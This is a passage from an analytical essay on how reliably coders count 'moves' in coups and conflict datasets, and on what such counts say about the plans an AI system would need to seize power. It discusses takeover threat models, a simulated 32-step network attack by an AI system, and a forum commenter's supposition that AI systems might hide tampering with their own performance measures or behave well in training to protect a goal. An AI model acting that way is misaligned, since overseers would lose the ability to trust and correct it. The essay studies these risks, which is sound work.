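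*What is Escalation?* (2024) applies a stricter rule to the same project's data, keeping a detail only if two experts, or one expert and a language model, had recorded it. The results were grouped by sentence and by the actors involved, for 475 crises. The experts alone produced 9,358 events, and adding the model raised the total by 65% to 15,487, which the paper says came "without compromising quality". The rule makes some increase almost inevitable, because the model's agreement can add details that only one expert recorded but cannot remove any that two experts recorded. A program that approved everything would have produced an even larger increase, so the growth alone is not evidence that the extra events are accurate.

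Douglass and colleagues also checked how much the original narratives left out. For the Cuban missile crisis, they collected 2,020 documents and identified 51 details that at least five of them mentioned. The narrative that the ICBe coders used contained 17 of these. For the crisis over Crimea and eastern Ukraine in 2014, it contained 23 of 30. Some of the missing details concerned the background to a crisis, such as Cuba's nationalisation of businesses. Even so, two coders who agreed perfectly about the missile crisis narrative could both have missed most of the 51 details.

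The researchers compare the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer the more closely one looks. Another dataset, of militarised disputes between states, records the whole missile crisis as a blockade, a show of force and a stalemate. At the other extreme, an automated system that scans the news for key words recorded 263 nuclear detonations between 1995 and 2019, far more than took place.

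### Language models as coders

A language model can code thousands of pages cheaply, and researchers have begun to test whether it divides events as people do. In *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans* (2023), Sebastian Michelmann and colleagues gave GPT-3 stories and a simpler version of the instructions that human participants receive. On average, its boundaries were closer to the human consensus than an individual person's were. This is encouraging, but the consensus averages out individual quirks, so a coder with very ordinary judgement would do well on this test.

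*Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments* (2025) extended the method to GPT-4 and LLaMA 3.0, using three narratives. The researchers deliberately kept the prompt vague, like Newtson's instructions. They defined an event as "an ongoing coherent situation" and told the model to copy the story word for word, starting a new line whenever one event ended and another began. They also requested "large events", so they had already chosen how coarse the units would be. A prompt for small events would presumably have produced more lines from the same story.

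Following a codebook is a different skill from dividing a story intuitively. In *Codebook LLMs* (2024), Halterman and Keith point out that there was little evidence on whether language models apply the definitions in real codebooks or ignore them. They collected codebooks for protest events, political violence and manifestos, along with texts that people had already coded, and proposed testing models in stages. Researchers first prepare the codebook and check that the model can handle its basic instructions. They then measure its accuracy without further training and analyse its errors before deciding whether to train it on examples. The models in the demonstration had 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so newer models may follow instructions much better. But the tests would still be useful, because a model can give a sensible answer based on the ordinary meaning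 of "coup" while ignoring a codebook's rule that the perpetrators must belong to the state.

For international crises, *ICBeLLM* (2024) found that an open-source model recovered about 72% of the events that human coders had recorded. Its researchers say the remaining disagreement is comparable to that between human experts. The test used only sentences on which the human coders had broadly agreed, with one event from each, which probably made it easier than ordinary coding. It also measured only the share of the human coders' events that the model found. A model that found all of those events but also invented twice as many would score 100%, even though its total would be far too high to use for counting moves.

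Two models may also agree because they make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is right 70% of the time about whether a sentence describes a move. If their errors are independent, they will give the same answer for 58% of the sentences (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they make exactly the same errors, they will agree about every sentence, but each will still be wrong 30% of the time. High agreement is therefore good evidence of accuracy only if we have reason to think the errors are independent.

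Language models probably do not code events independently of one another. Different companies often use similar training methods and overlapping text, which probably includes the same historians' accounts of famous events. If two models both call the capture of Atahuallpa decisive, they may be repeating Jared Diamond's phrase instead of judging the evidence separately. Human coders can share habits too, especially if one person trained them all, but researchers can at least recruit people from different countries or academic traditions. A model's agreement with human experts is more informative than its agreement with another model, though it still shows only that the model codes as the experts do. The human coding is itself a judgement, since there is no official list of the moves in the Cuban missile crisis to check it against.

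### The missing test for decisive moves

None of these studies asked coders which moves were decisive in a seizure of power. The film experiments asked people only where one unit ended and another began. The ICBe coders' record of whether an event made relations more or less hostile is perhaps the nearest equivalent, but hostility is usually visible in the text. Judging whether a move was decisive requires judging what would have happened without it. Nobody has measured agreement on that, but it would probably be lower than the 65% that ICBe's experts reached on the content of the text.

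The test would not be hard to run. Several coders would independently divide the same account of a coup into moves, and a researcher would report their totals and calculate gamma. The coders would then estimate the swing of each move on a common list. Because that list would be fixed, an ordinary measure of agreement would work for this step. Keeping the steps separate would show whether coders disagreed mainly about what the moves were or about which of them decided the outcome. If they disagreed mainly about what the moves were, the codebook would need a clearer rule for dividing them. A clearer rule might not help much if they disagreed mainly about which moves were decisive, because they could hold different beliefs about how coups succeed.

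## How does disagreement between coders change a comparison between cases?

Two coders who report different totals may still agree about which of two seizures took more moves. A coder who divides every event finely will report high numbers for both cases, but her comparison between them can be sound. Other disagreements change which case has the higher count.

### Splitting habits, noise and uneven records

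Suppose coder A finds 6 moves in one coup and 9 in another. Coder B, who always divides events twice as finely, finds 12 and 18. The gap between the coups is 3 moves for A and 6 for B, but both say that the second coup had 1.5 times as many. A splitting habit multiplies a coder's counts, so it is easier to work with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

ln(count) = case effect + coder effect + noise

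The case effect reflects how many moves the case contains under the codebook. The coder effect reflects how readily a coder splits events into separate moves, and here B's is higher than A's by ln 2, or 0.69. Noise is whatever varies from one coding to the next, such as an overlooked sentence. The table omits noise to isolate the coder effect.

| Who codes | First coup | Second coup | Difference in logarithms |
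|---|---|---|---|
| A codes both | 6 | 9 | 0.41 |
| B codes both | 12 | 18 | 0.41 |
| A codes the first, B the second | 6 | 18 | 1.10 |
| B codes the first, A the second | 12 | 9 | −0.29 |

When one person codes both coups, the coder effect is in both logarithms and cancels when we subtract them. When different people code them, the effect stays in the result. The second coup then appears to have three times as many moves as the first, or fewer, depending on who coded which. A project that gives Brumaire to a reader of French and Petrograd to a reader of Russian has this problem.

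Noise doesn't cancel even if one person codes both coups. Suppose the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, so that a typical error makes a count about a third too high or a quarter too low. The difference between the two logarithms then has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or 0.42. If the second coup really has 1.5 times as many moves and the noise follows a bell curve, a single coder will put the coups in the wrong order about 17% of the time. If four coders each code both coups and we average their logarithms, this falls to about 3%.

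Averaging coders' counts does not reduce error that depends on the case. Every coder finds more moves in a coup with a detailed record, as happened with the extra accounts of Petrograd. The model includes this error in the case effect, so ten coders could agree exactly and all be wrong about which seizure had more moves.

The model also assumes that a coder's habit is the same in every case, which is doubtful. A coder who tends to split events can do so only where the source gives enough detail. In a one-page summary of one coup, A might find 2 moves and B might find 3. In a full chapter on another coup, A might find 4 and B 16. A would say that the second coup had twice as many moves as the first, while B would say it had more than five times as many.

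### A reversal

Suppose that A still finds 6 and 9 moves, but B finds 14 and 12. A counts 50% more moves in the second coup than in the first, while B counts slightly fewer. A difference in splitting habits cannot explain this by itself, because it would multiply both of B's counts by the same factor, which never changes which is larger. Either the counts are noisy or the coders apply the codebook differently to these two cases. Asking each coder to code both coups again some weeks later would help to tell which. If B keeps finding more moves in the first coup, she probably reads some rule differently from A.

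The two coders disagree about which coup had more decisive moves, so their average counts, 10 for the first and 10.5 for the second, don't establish that the second had more. A third coder could easily reverse the half-move difference.

The counts still support some weaker claims. Both coders counted between 6 and 14 moves in each coup. Neither counted more than 1.5 times as many moves in one coup as in the other, so the counts don't support the claim that the second was several times as complicated. If A counted 40 moves in a third seizure and B counted 70, they would agree that it had more than either coup. B also divides events more finely than A in both cases, but the ratio between their counts varies from 2.3 to 1.3, so converting B's counts into A's with a single correction factor is risky.

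### How unreliable counts weaken a correlation

A researcher with many seizures might ask whether those with more moves succeed less often. Noise in the counts makes any such relationship look weaker than it is. Statisticians measure the noise by a variable's reliability, the share of the variation in the measurements that comes from real differences between cases. If the errors are random, then:

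observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the counts × reliability of the success coding)

Suppose the true correlation between the number of moves and success is −0.50. The counts have a reliability of 0.60, and the coding of success has a reliability of 0.90 because catalogues disagree about some outcomes. The researcher should expect to observe the true correlation multiplied by the square root of 0.60 × 0.90, or 0.73, which gives about −0.37. The counts would then appear to explain about 13% of the variation in success instead of 25%.

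This happens because random errors spread the counts out without making them any more closely related to success. Udny Yule warned in *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* that merely adding observations does not remove the difference. A thousand seizures would give a more precise estimate of −0.37, not of −0.50. The researcher would also need about 56 seizures to have an 80% chance of detecting the weaker correlation with a standard significance test, compared with 29 if she could measure everything perfectly. Few historical seizures have records good enough for this kind of coding.

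If she knows the reliabilities, she can divide the observed correlation by 0.73 to recover the true one. Charles Spearman devised this correction, and Spearman (1910) described an objection that it holds only for truly "accidental" errors. His critics pointed out that practice or fatigue, which also affect coders, may make a person's second measurement differ from the first, in which case the two may not measure the same thing.

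Errors that depend on the case are a more serious problem for the correction. Suppose successful and failed coups both average 8 moves, but coders find 90% of the moves in the successes, because the winners left memoirs and archives, and only 50% in the failures. They will count an average of 7.2 moves in successes and 4 in failures, so the number of moves will seem to be related to success when it isn't. Correcting this false correlation by dividing it by 0.73 would make it even larger.

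### Civilian deaths in Mexico

Researchers who count violent events have had this problem with real data. In 2023, Clionadh Raleigh, Roudabeh Kishi and Andrew Linke compared their own dataset, the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED), with three others, including one from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research group. They reported that ACLED had 6,739 civilian deaths in Mexico in 2021, more than 81% of all the violent deaths it recorded there, which made Mexico the most dangerous place in the world for civilians. They gave UCDP's figure as 28. They attributed such discrepancies to the datasets' definitions of conflict, inclusion criteria and sources.

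UCDP's director, Öberg (2025), disputed almost all of this in *Measurement Sophistry*. Öberg explained that the 28 deaths belong to a single category, deliberate attacks on unarmed civilians by an organised group, and that UCDP's other categories also include civilians. UCDP recorded almost 19,000 deaths in Mexico that year. It identified 110 of the dead as civilians and 262 as gang members, and classified the rest as unknown because its coders could not tell from the sources. Öberg calculated from the 81% figure that ACLED must have recorded only about 8,320 deaths in total.

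UCDP therefore records more than twice as many deaths as ACLED, while ACLED records about sixty times as many identified civilians. The main difference is how each project treats a victim whose status is unclear. *Measurement issues in conflict event data* (Öberg and Yilmaz 2025) re-examined the cases in the 2023 article and attributed most of the differences to secondary coding rules like this one, standards for evaluating sources, and misrepresentations of UCDP's data, not mainly to sourcing or the thresholds for including a conflict. A codebook for moves needs similar secondary rules, such as what to do when a source reports an attack but not who ordered it.

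UCDP's caution also makes some comparisons between countries unreliable. The number of civilian deaths it identifies depends on how well the sources describe the dead, so a country with careful local reporting could appear more dangerous for civilians than Mexico even if far fewer civilians died there.

Öberg also disputed a claim by Raleigh and her colleagues that UCDP had no record of violence by militias of the Pokot, a people in Kenya, although ACLED had recorded about 600 deaths. He replied that UCDP had recorded nine separate conflicts between the Pokot and their neighbours from 1997 to 2020, with more than twice as many deaths as ACLED. He also noted that ACLED's review of 2022 left the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region out of the year's deadliest conflicts. UCDP recorded over 162,000 deaths in that war, more than in any other conflict that year.

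Both sides were defending their own datasets, so neither is neutral. But anyone can check whether UCDP's data include the Pokot conflicts, and if they do, the 2023 article was wrong about them. Öberg accepts that ACLED's wider definition lets it include some violence outside UCDP's scope, such as killings in the Philippine drug war.

### Rechecking two centuries of disputes

Scholars of war often use a list of militarised interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. Gibler, Miller and Little spent five years trying to reproduce the list's coding for 1816 to 2001 by strictly applying its own rules. In *An Analysis of the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) Dataset, 1816-2001*, they recommended dropping 251 disputes, over 10% of the total, because they either could not find a military incident in the historical record or found that the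 list already included the dispute elsewhere. They also linked 75 disputes to other cases, disagreeing with the original coding about where one dispute ends and the next begins. They could not identify 19 disputes at all.

In *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, Gibler, Miller and Little report making major changes to 34% of the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) data, affecting dates, outcomes, deaths and the number of participants. They also report that the corrections had important implications for several influential studies of international conflict.

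The list's defenders accepted many of the corrections but not that conclusion. In *Updating The Militarized Interstate Dispute Data* (2020), Palmer, D'Orazio, Kenwick and McManus agreed with about 76% of the recommended drops and merges. They argued that some findings had changed because of how Gibler and his colleagues repeated the earlier studies, and that the remaining differences were "rare and modest in scope". In *The Importance of Correct Measurement* (2021), Miller, Gibler and Little answered that both replications by Palmer and his colleagues contained substantial errors, and that more than ten thousand changed values were still left unexamined. Palmer and his colleagues defended their replications again in *The Militarized Interstate Dispute Dataset*.

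Both groups therefore agree that the original list had many mistakes, but they disagree about whether the mistakes matter. A list can be wrong in one case out of ten and still support the same general conclusions, especially if the mistakes have little to do with the question. The only way to find out is to rerun the analysis, and the exchange shows that people dispute the choices involved in that too.

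*Heterogeneity in the Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs), 1816–2001* (2016) describes an error that depends on the case. Coders had used two rules for what counts as a dispute. Most entries record military action by one state against another. Others record a state's action against private citizens, such as a fishing crew, and are included only because the citizens' government protested. A government that protests often will therefore appear in more disputes than one that receives the same treatment without protesting. According to the article, this variation biases most analyses of conflict. More careful coders would not remove the bias, because they would be following the same two rules.

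### What successes alone cannot tell us

Researchers who study how seizures of power succeed often collect only successes, so they cannot tell whether the number of moves was related to the result. Suppose there are two imaginary histories in which plans are either short, with 5 moves, or long, with 20.

| | Short plans tried | Short plans that succeeded | Long plans tried | Long plans that succeeded |
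|---|---|---|---|---|
| First history | 100 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| Second history | 160 | 40 | 40 | 10 |

In the first history, short plans succeed 40% of the time and long ones 10%. In the second, both succeed 25% of the time, but short plans are tried more often. Both histories produce 40 successful short plans and 10 successful long ones. Someone who studied only the successes would find that 80% were short and might conclude that short plans work better, which is true only in the first history.

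Successes alone can also mislead us about how long a typical attempt is. In the first history, successful plans average 8 moves and failed ones 14. Failed plotters may make many moves because their plan was complicated, or because things went wrong and they kept trying to recover.

Adding failures to the sample creates a different problem, because interrupted plots look short. If the police arrest the plotters after the third of twenty planned moves, a coder will record three. To compare failures fairly with successes, she would have to estimate how many moves the plotters intended, using confessions or captured documents that may not exist. The catalogues also omit many plots that never became attempts. Including failures is still better than leaving them out, but a researcher should report planned and completed moves separately.

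### How far the remedies go

Writing the codebook before anyone counts stops a researcher from adjusting the rules until the cases come out in the order she expected. It should also reduce disagreement between coders, but they can still read the same rule differently, and a rule may suit some cases badly. Raleigh and her colleagues argued that fixed definitions miss new forms of violence. Öberg replied that without a stable definition nobody could measure a trend, because the thing measured would keep changing. His argument seems stronger for comparisons, though a codebook for military coups would handle a gradual seizure like Turkey's badly. One compromise is to test the rules on cases outside the comparison, revise them, and then leave them unchanged. If the rules have to change later, the coders need to recode every case.

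If the same coders code every case, their splitting habits cancel, as in the first table, but noise remains, and so does any habit that varies with the source. Someone who codes Peru last, after months of practice, may also apply the rules differently from when she started with Brumaire, so each coder should take the cases in a different random order. If nobody can read the sources for every case, the coders could all code a few cases in common to estimate how much more finely one divides events than another. That estimate can be unreliable if it rests on only two cases, as the reversal above shows.

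Using sources of similar length reduces the advantage of a well-documented case, but it doesn't make the level of detail equal. Twenty pages would cover Brumaire at ten pages a day but the conquest of Peru at half a page a year, so a coder would probably find far fewer moves in Peru for the same amount of activity. Shortening the sources also can't recover moves that nobody recorded. For Darfur, in Sudan, Croicu and Eck compared troop movements recorded by a peacekeeping mission with those in ACLED and, according to Öberg, found no overlap. News reports cover deaths much better than troop movements, so a bloodless coup may appear to have fewer moves than a violent one that followed the same plan.

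Longer sources can also add different kinds of events. *Expanding the Coverage of Conflict Event Datasets* (2023) describes trials in which extra sources added events that often differed systematically from those already recorded. A useful check is to code each case twice, once from a short account and once from a long one, and see whether the order of the cases changes.

The researcher can report the count of decisive moves at several thresholds instead of one. Suppose the six-move seizure from earlier, with swings of 0.05, 0.30, 0.25, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.05, is compared with a four-move seizure with swings of 0.28, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.18. Both start with a 0.10 chance of success and end at 1.

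| A move is decisive if its swing exceeds | Six-move seizure | Four-move seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.29 | 1 | 0 |

At the 0.10 threshold, the four-move seizure had more decisive moves, but the result changes twice across the full table. Every row relies on the same estimates of the swings, which hindsight may have distorted.

Researchers can also give a range for each judgement. *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation Dataset, 1816-2014* (Gibler and Miller, 2024) gives a range of deaths for every conflict instead of leaving some figures blank. *The underreported death toll of wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of UCDP's own coders to reassess death tolls in terms of probabilities. A coder of decisive moves could likewise give each swing a lowest and highest plausible value. If she put the swing of 0.18 between 0.08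 and 0.28, the four-move seizure would have three or four decisive moves at the 0.10 threshold, and the six-move seizure might tie with it.

The most cautious remedy is to claim only the rankings that hold under every rule. This avoids results that depend on one arbitrary choice, but it can leave very little to report, as it did for Brumaire, Petrograd and Peru. A ranking that holds under every rule can still be wrong if all the counts came from the same uneven sources.

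If one of the counting rules treats every seizure as a single move, all the cases tie under that rule, so no strict ranking can hold under every rule on the list. A researcher could make a ranking hold or fail by choosing which rules to try, so she needs to write the list, with a reason for each rule, before she sees any counts.

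## What can a count of moves say about the plan an AI system would need?

Even if every coder agreed on the number of moves in Bonaparte's coup, that number would describe only what his side did in 1799. Someone using it to judge the risk from AI wants to know how many steps an AI system would have to work out beforehand, and how likely it would be to get through them all. To infer this from the count, we need further assumptions, and the most basic is that longer plans are harder for AI systems in a way that matters.

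### Would long-term planning give AI systems an advantage?

*AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) argued that AI systems would gain little advantage over people from long-term planning. Barak and Edelman expected AI to surpass people in many technical fields, including software engineering and hacking. They doubted that this advantage would extend to goals such as raising a company's value over a decade or taking over the world, which take a long time and involve many people whose behaviour is hard to predict.

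They compare such goals to weather forecasting. A sophisticated model easily beats a simple one over a few days, but the advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead, until neither does much better than a rule of thumb. If companies and countries are similarly chaotic, extra intelligence brings diminishing returns over long periods. They also cite Swedish army entrance tests. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with about 1.2 for doctors. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

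Barak and Edelman also think the relevant contest is between an AI system with long-term goals and people helped by AI systems with short-term goals. They imagine one firm with an AI chief executive and another with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They doubt that the first firm would have a large advantage, even though its leader might be more intelligent.

In the discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that economies are unlike the weather because wealth and technology keep growing, which leaves plenty of room for a better planner to benefit. Barak answered that a fairly simple rule can capture the predictable part of the future, and that the rest is noise. Another commenter thought the evidence about chief executives showed very little, since experience and other abilities also matter and companies don't always choose the best candidate.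 Edelman, posting as benedelman, agreed that this might be the weakest point in the essay.

A different reply is more relevant to counting moves. One commenter argued that an AI system with no advantage in long plans would choose a short plan that used the skills in which it did have an advantage. The limit described in the essay would then protect people only if every workable plan were long, and a low count for past seizures would be some evidence that short plans can work. benedelman asked another critic why a system without superhuman planning would be more likely to take over than ambitious people with AI tools of their own. That is a good question about who would win, but it doesn't show that the plan has to be long.

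The commenters also disagreed about whether AI systems would acquire long-term goals. One thought developers might produce them by accident. If a system tampers with the measurements of its own performance, and its developers penalise the tampering they discover later, training may favour systems that hide it for longer. The commenter guessed there was a 40% chance of a significant problem with such tampering. A system with a long-term goal might also behave well in training so that the developers leave its goal alone. benedelman called this speculative but plausible, and replied that it would have to happen extremely consistently to refute the essay, because people could otherwise use systems without such goals.

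Nobody in this exchange had a measurement of how well AI systems carry out plans that take years, and there still isn't one. AI systems can now complete far longer tasks than they could in 2022, but the tasks used to test them would take a person hours or days, and almost none involve opponents trying to stop the system.

### Executed moves and planned moves

For a given set of permitted actions, the number of moves a party made equals the length of its plan only if it planned every move in advance, carried out the whole plan and never changed the plan along the way.

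Leaders who improvise make more moves than they planned. Sieyès's plan for Brumaire had three steps (the resignations, the threat to the councils and the new commission), but the coder found ten leadership decisions in the narrow window. Some of the extra decisions filled in details, such as where to put the troops. Others were responses to trouble, such as Lucien's appeal to the guard after his brother's visit to the Five Hundred went badly wrong.

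Careful preparation can make a count of moves understate the plan. If the plotters prepare two ways to carry out each of four moves, they have worked out eight moves, but they carry out only four if their first choice works each time. A coder who reads a history of the coup may never learn about the other four.

Peru is the extreme case. The wide window contains 34 leadership decisions, but nobody had a plan with 34 steps. Pizarro had been dead for about thirty years when Toledo ordered the final invasion, and each generation of officials dealt with the situation it inherited.

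For an AI system, the most important quantity may therefore be how far ahead the planner had to look at any one time. A planner who sees the result of each move before choosing the next can look only a short way ahead, but some moves have to be prepared in advance. Sieyès had to recruit a general before the first public step, because once he needed troops it would have been too late to look for one.

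Plotters rarely leave letters or drafts that show how far ahead they planned. Memoirs are a poor substitute, since a successful plotter has reason to present improvisation as foresight.

### How the chance of success falls with the number of moves

Suppose we did know the number of steps. The simplest forecast gives every step the same chance of succeeding, if the earlier ones have succeeded, and assumes that one failure ruins the plan:

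P(plan succeeds) = (reliability per move)ⁿ

where n is the number of moves. At 90% reliability, a plan of 4 moves succeeds 66% of the time, 12 moves 28% of the time, and 40 moves only 1.5% of the time. A forecaster who accepts a count of 4 will think the plan is likely to work, and one who accepts 40 will consider it almost hopeless.

Barak and Edelman apply similar reasoning to training. If a system gets a reward only at the end of a long series of actions, and each action might lead to a dead end, its chance of ever receiving a useful reward falls exponentially with the length of the series. They add that a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but a system acting in the real world cannot.

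The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that a failure can't be repaired. If the party can try each move a second time, and the second attempt also has a 90% chance of success, each move's overall chance rises to 99%. A 40-move plan then succeeds 67% of the time, about as often as a 4-move plan without second attempts. But in a seizure of power, a failed attempt often warns the other side. A captain who fails to take the railway station on Monday will probably find more guards there on Tuesday, so his second attempt would be less likely to succeed than his first.

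Assuming that every move is equally reliable can also be misleading. Suppose eleven of twelve moves succeed 99% of the time and the other succeeds 40% of the time. Twelve moves at the average rate of 94% would all succeed about 48% of the time, but this plan succeeds only 36% of the time. Nearly all of the risk comes from one move, and a count gives that move no more weight than the others.

### Changing the grain without changing the reliability

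Suppose one coder divides a seizure of power into 4 moves, and another divides each of those into ten, making 40. If both assume that each move succeeds 90% of the time, the first forecasts a 66% chance of overall success and the second forecasts 1.5%, although the party would do exactly the same things. The mistake is to change how finely the moves are divided while keeping the success rate per move fixed. If a large move succeeds 90% of the time and consists of ten equally risky parts, each part must succeed about 99% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.90. With the more precise figure of 98.95%, forty parts give 66% again.

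A reliability figure applies only to moves of a particular size. A forecaster who takes the number of moves from a historian and the reliability from an AI test has to show that the historian's moves are comparable to those in the test.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a model in which it doesn't matter how finely a task is divided into steps. He used data from METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. METR gave AI systems 170 tasks, mostly in software and cybersecurity, and recorded how long people took to do them. It then estimated each system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people.

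Ord's model has a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of failing in the next minute of work, if the system hasn't failed yet, is always the same. The minutes are those that a person would need, not the minutes that the system takes. The success rate then falls in the same way as the amount of a radioactive substance:

P(success) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

where t is the length of the task and T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, which acts as the system's half-life. On this model, it makes no difference whether we describe a task as one hour of work, six pieces of ten minutes, or one piece of twenty minutes and forty of one minute. Only the total matters, so the two coders who count 4 and 40 moves would make the same forecast if they agreed on the total working time.

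In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. If a system has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also implies that the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon. METR had measured these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system in that data. That ratio is about a quarter, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. He described the fit as only suggestive and said it was unknown whether the model would work for other kinds of task.

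### Evidence that the hazard falls

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that his earlier model was probably wrong. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

P(success) = 0.5^((t / T₅₀)ᵏ)

The extra number, k, is called the shape. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and we get the earlier model. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so a system that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI system, with values clustered around 0.6 that changed little as systems improved. For people, k was about 0.37.

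With a shape of 0.6, a task twice as long as the 50% horizon has a success rate of 0.5 raised to the power 2⁰·⁶, or 1.52, which is 35% instead of 25%. A system that gets through the first half, which happens half the time, then has a 70% chance of getting through the second. Treating the halves as separate tasks, each starting afresh, would bring the success rate back to 25%. So how finely a coder divides the work does matter, at least when the coder splits one long task into several and treats each as a fresh start.

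The hazard could fall even if systems don't become more reliable as they work. Ord pointed out in the 2025 paper that some tasks may be easier per minute than others, and that averaging them produces the same pattern. Suppose that, at a certain length, half the tasks have a 90% success rate and half have 10%, for an average of 50%. If each task's hazard is constant, doubling the length gives 81% and 1%, an average of 41%. The hazard seems to fall only because most of the hard attempts have already failed. For a single plan of known difficulty, the constant-hazard forecast might still be right.

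Jacob Hilton offers another explanation in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. He suggests that a long task is harder mainly because it is more likely to contain one very difficult part. In his model, a task and an AI system each draw random numbers, with more draws for longer tasks and for stronger systems, and the system succeeds if it has the highest number. If the number of draws for a task is proportional to its length, the formula is very simple:

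P(success) = T₅₀ / (T₅₀ + t)

At twice the 50% horizon, this formula gives a one in three chance of success. It also implies that one measure of how steeply success falls with task length should be 1 for every system. Hilton calculated this measure for fourteen AI systems and found values between 0.71 and 1.13, compared with 0.56 for people. He thinks the values tend to be slightly low because a task's length is only a rough guide to its difficulty.

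The table compares the models. All of the percentages follow from the formulas above.

| Length of task, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Falling hazard, shape 0.6 (AI systems) | Falling hazard, shape 0.37 (people) | Hardest part decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% | 91% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% | 33% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% | 20% |
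| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% | 9% |

The models for AI systems give fairly similar forecasts up to twice the horizon, but at ten times the horizon one forecast is about ninety times another. Hilton accepts that neither his model nor the constant-hazard model is perfect. His leaves out failures on the easier parts of a task, while the constant-hazard model leaves out a system's ability to recover from small mistakes. In a reply to Hilton, Ord suggested modelling a task as a series of challenges of varying difficulty, all of which the system must pass, and said he expected something to replace his own model eventually.

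The data are also weak at success rates well above 50%, which someone with a single chance to seize power would presumably want. Ord reports that METR's own curve fits the data only slightly better than the Weibull curve, yet the 99% horizon on the Weibull curve is one-twentieth as long. He concludes that nobody knows how long a task AI systems can complete with 99% reliability.

### Hours of human work and designers' steps

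METR has measured much longer time horizons since the 2025 paper. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updated in May 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because too few of its current tasks were that long. In June it described its figures for a newer system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as not robust.

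The tasks behind these horizons differ from a seizure of power in kind as well as length. As Ord notes in his summary of METR's caveats, a computer could score every task, the systems did not interact with other agents, and the limits on resources were lax. A seizure of power is different in all of these respects. Other people decide the result, often by changing their minds about who will win, and those attempting it are usually short of time, money or loyal troops.

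The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, counts steps, which look more like moves. In the simulated company network it built, a complete attack consists of 32 steps. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 in three out of ten attempts, with an average of 22 steps across the attempts.

The designers of the simulation decided where one step ended and the next began. If each of the 32 steps were equally hard, completing the whole attack 30% of the time would imply a reliability of about 96% per step. If the designers had divided the same attack into 16 larger steps, the figure would be about 93%, although the system's performance would be unchanged. The estimate is also uncertain because it rests on only ten attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, or a reliability of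 between 92% and 99% for each of the 32 steps.

These step counts are still useful for comparing systems, because every system is given the same network and the same list. A system that averages 22 steps did better than one that averages 16. But a step in this simulation has no fixed relation to a leadership decision in Petrograd, and nobody has applied one codebook to both.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

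In most tasks, the number of steps depends on who counts them, but the Tower of Hanoi has a definite count. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 3 discs take 7 moves, 10 take 1,023, and 20 take 1,048,575. A researcher can make the solution as long as she likes by adding discs, without changing the rules, which makes the puzzle a good test of whether the number of moves measures difficulty.

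In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to test AI systems that write out their reasoning before answering. Accuracy collapsed once a puzzle was large enough, and giving the systems the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not prevent this. The researchers took the collapse as evidence of a basic limit on the systems' reasoning.

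Their results also showed that difficulty depended on more than the number of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi before its first mistake. In a river-crossing puzzle, where the player ferries people across in a small boat without leaving certain people together, it went wrong after about four moves, though the whole solution was far shorter than the Tower of Hanoi's. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the systems had seen few large river-crossing puzzles in their training data.

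Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed an AI system as a co-author. He argued that the systems had run out of room to write down every move, and that some did much better when he asked for a program to print the solution. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. Lawsen later said that he had written the paper as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but he was right about the impossible puzzles, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three people.

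He also objected to measuring difficulty by the length of the solution. A player who knows the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi never has to search, because the next move is always obvious. In the river crossing, several moves are usually possible, and a player may follow a bad one for a while without getting closer to a solution, so a short solution can be harder to find than a long one.

In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that they had solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi with language models, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Each call gave a model the procedure and the current position and asked for a single move. The program collected several answers for every move, discarded any that showed signs of confusion, and made a move only when it led the others by a set number of votes.

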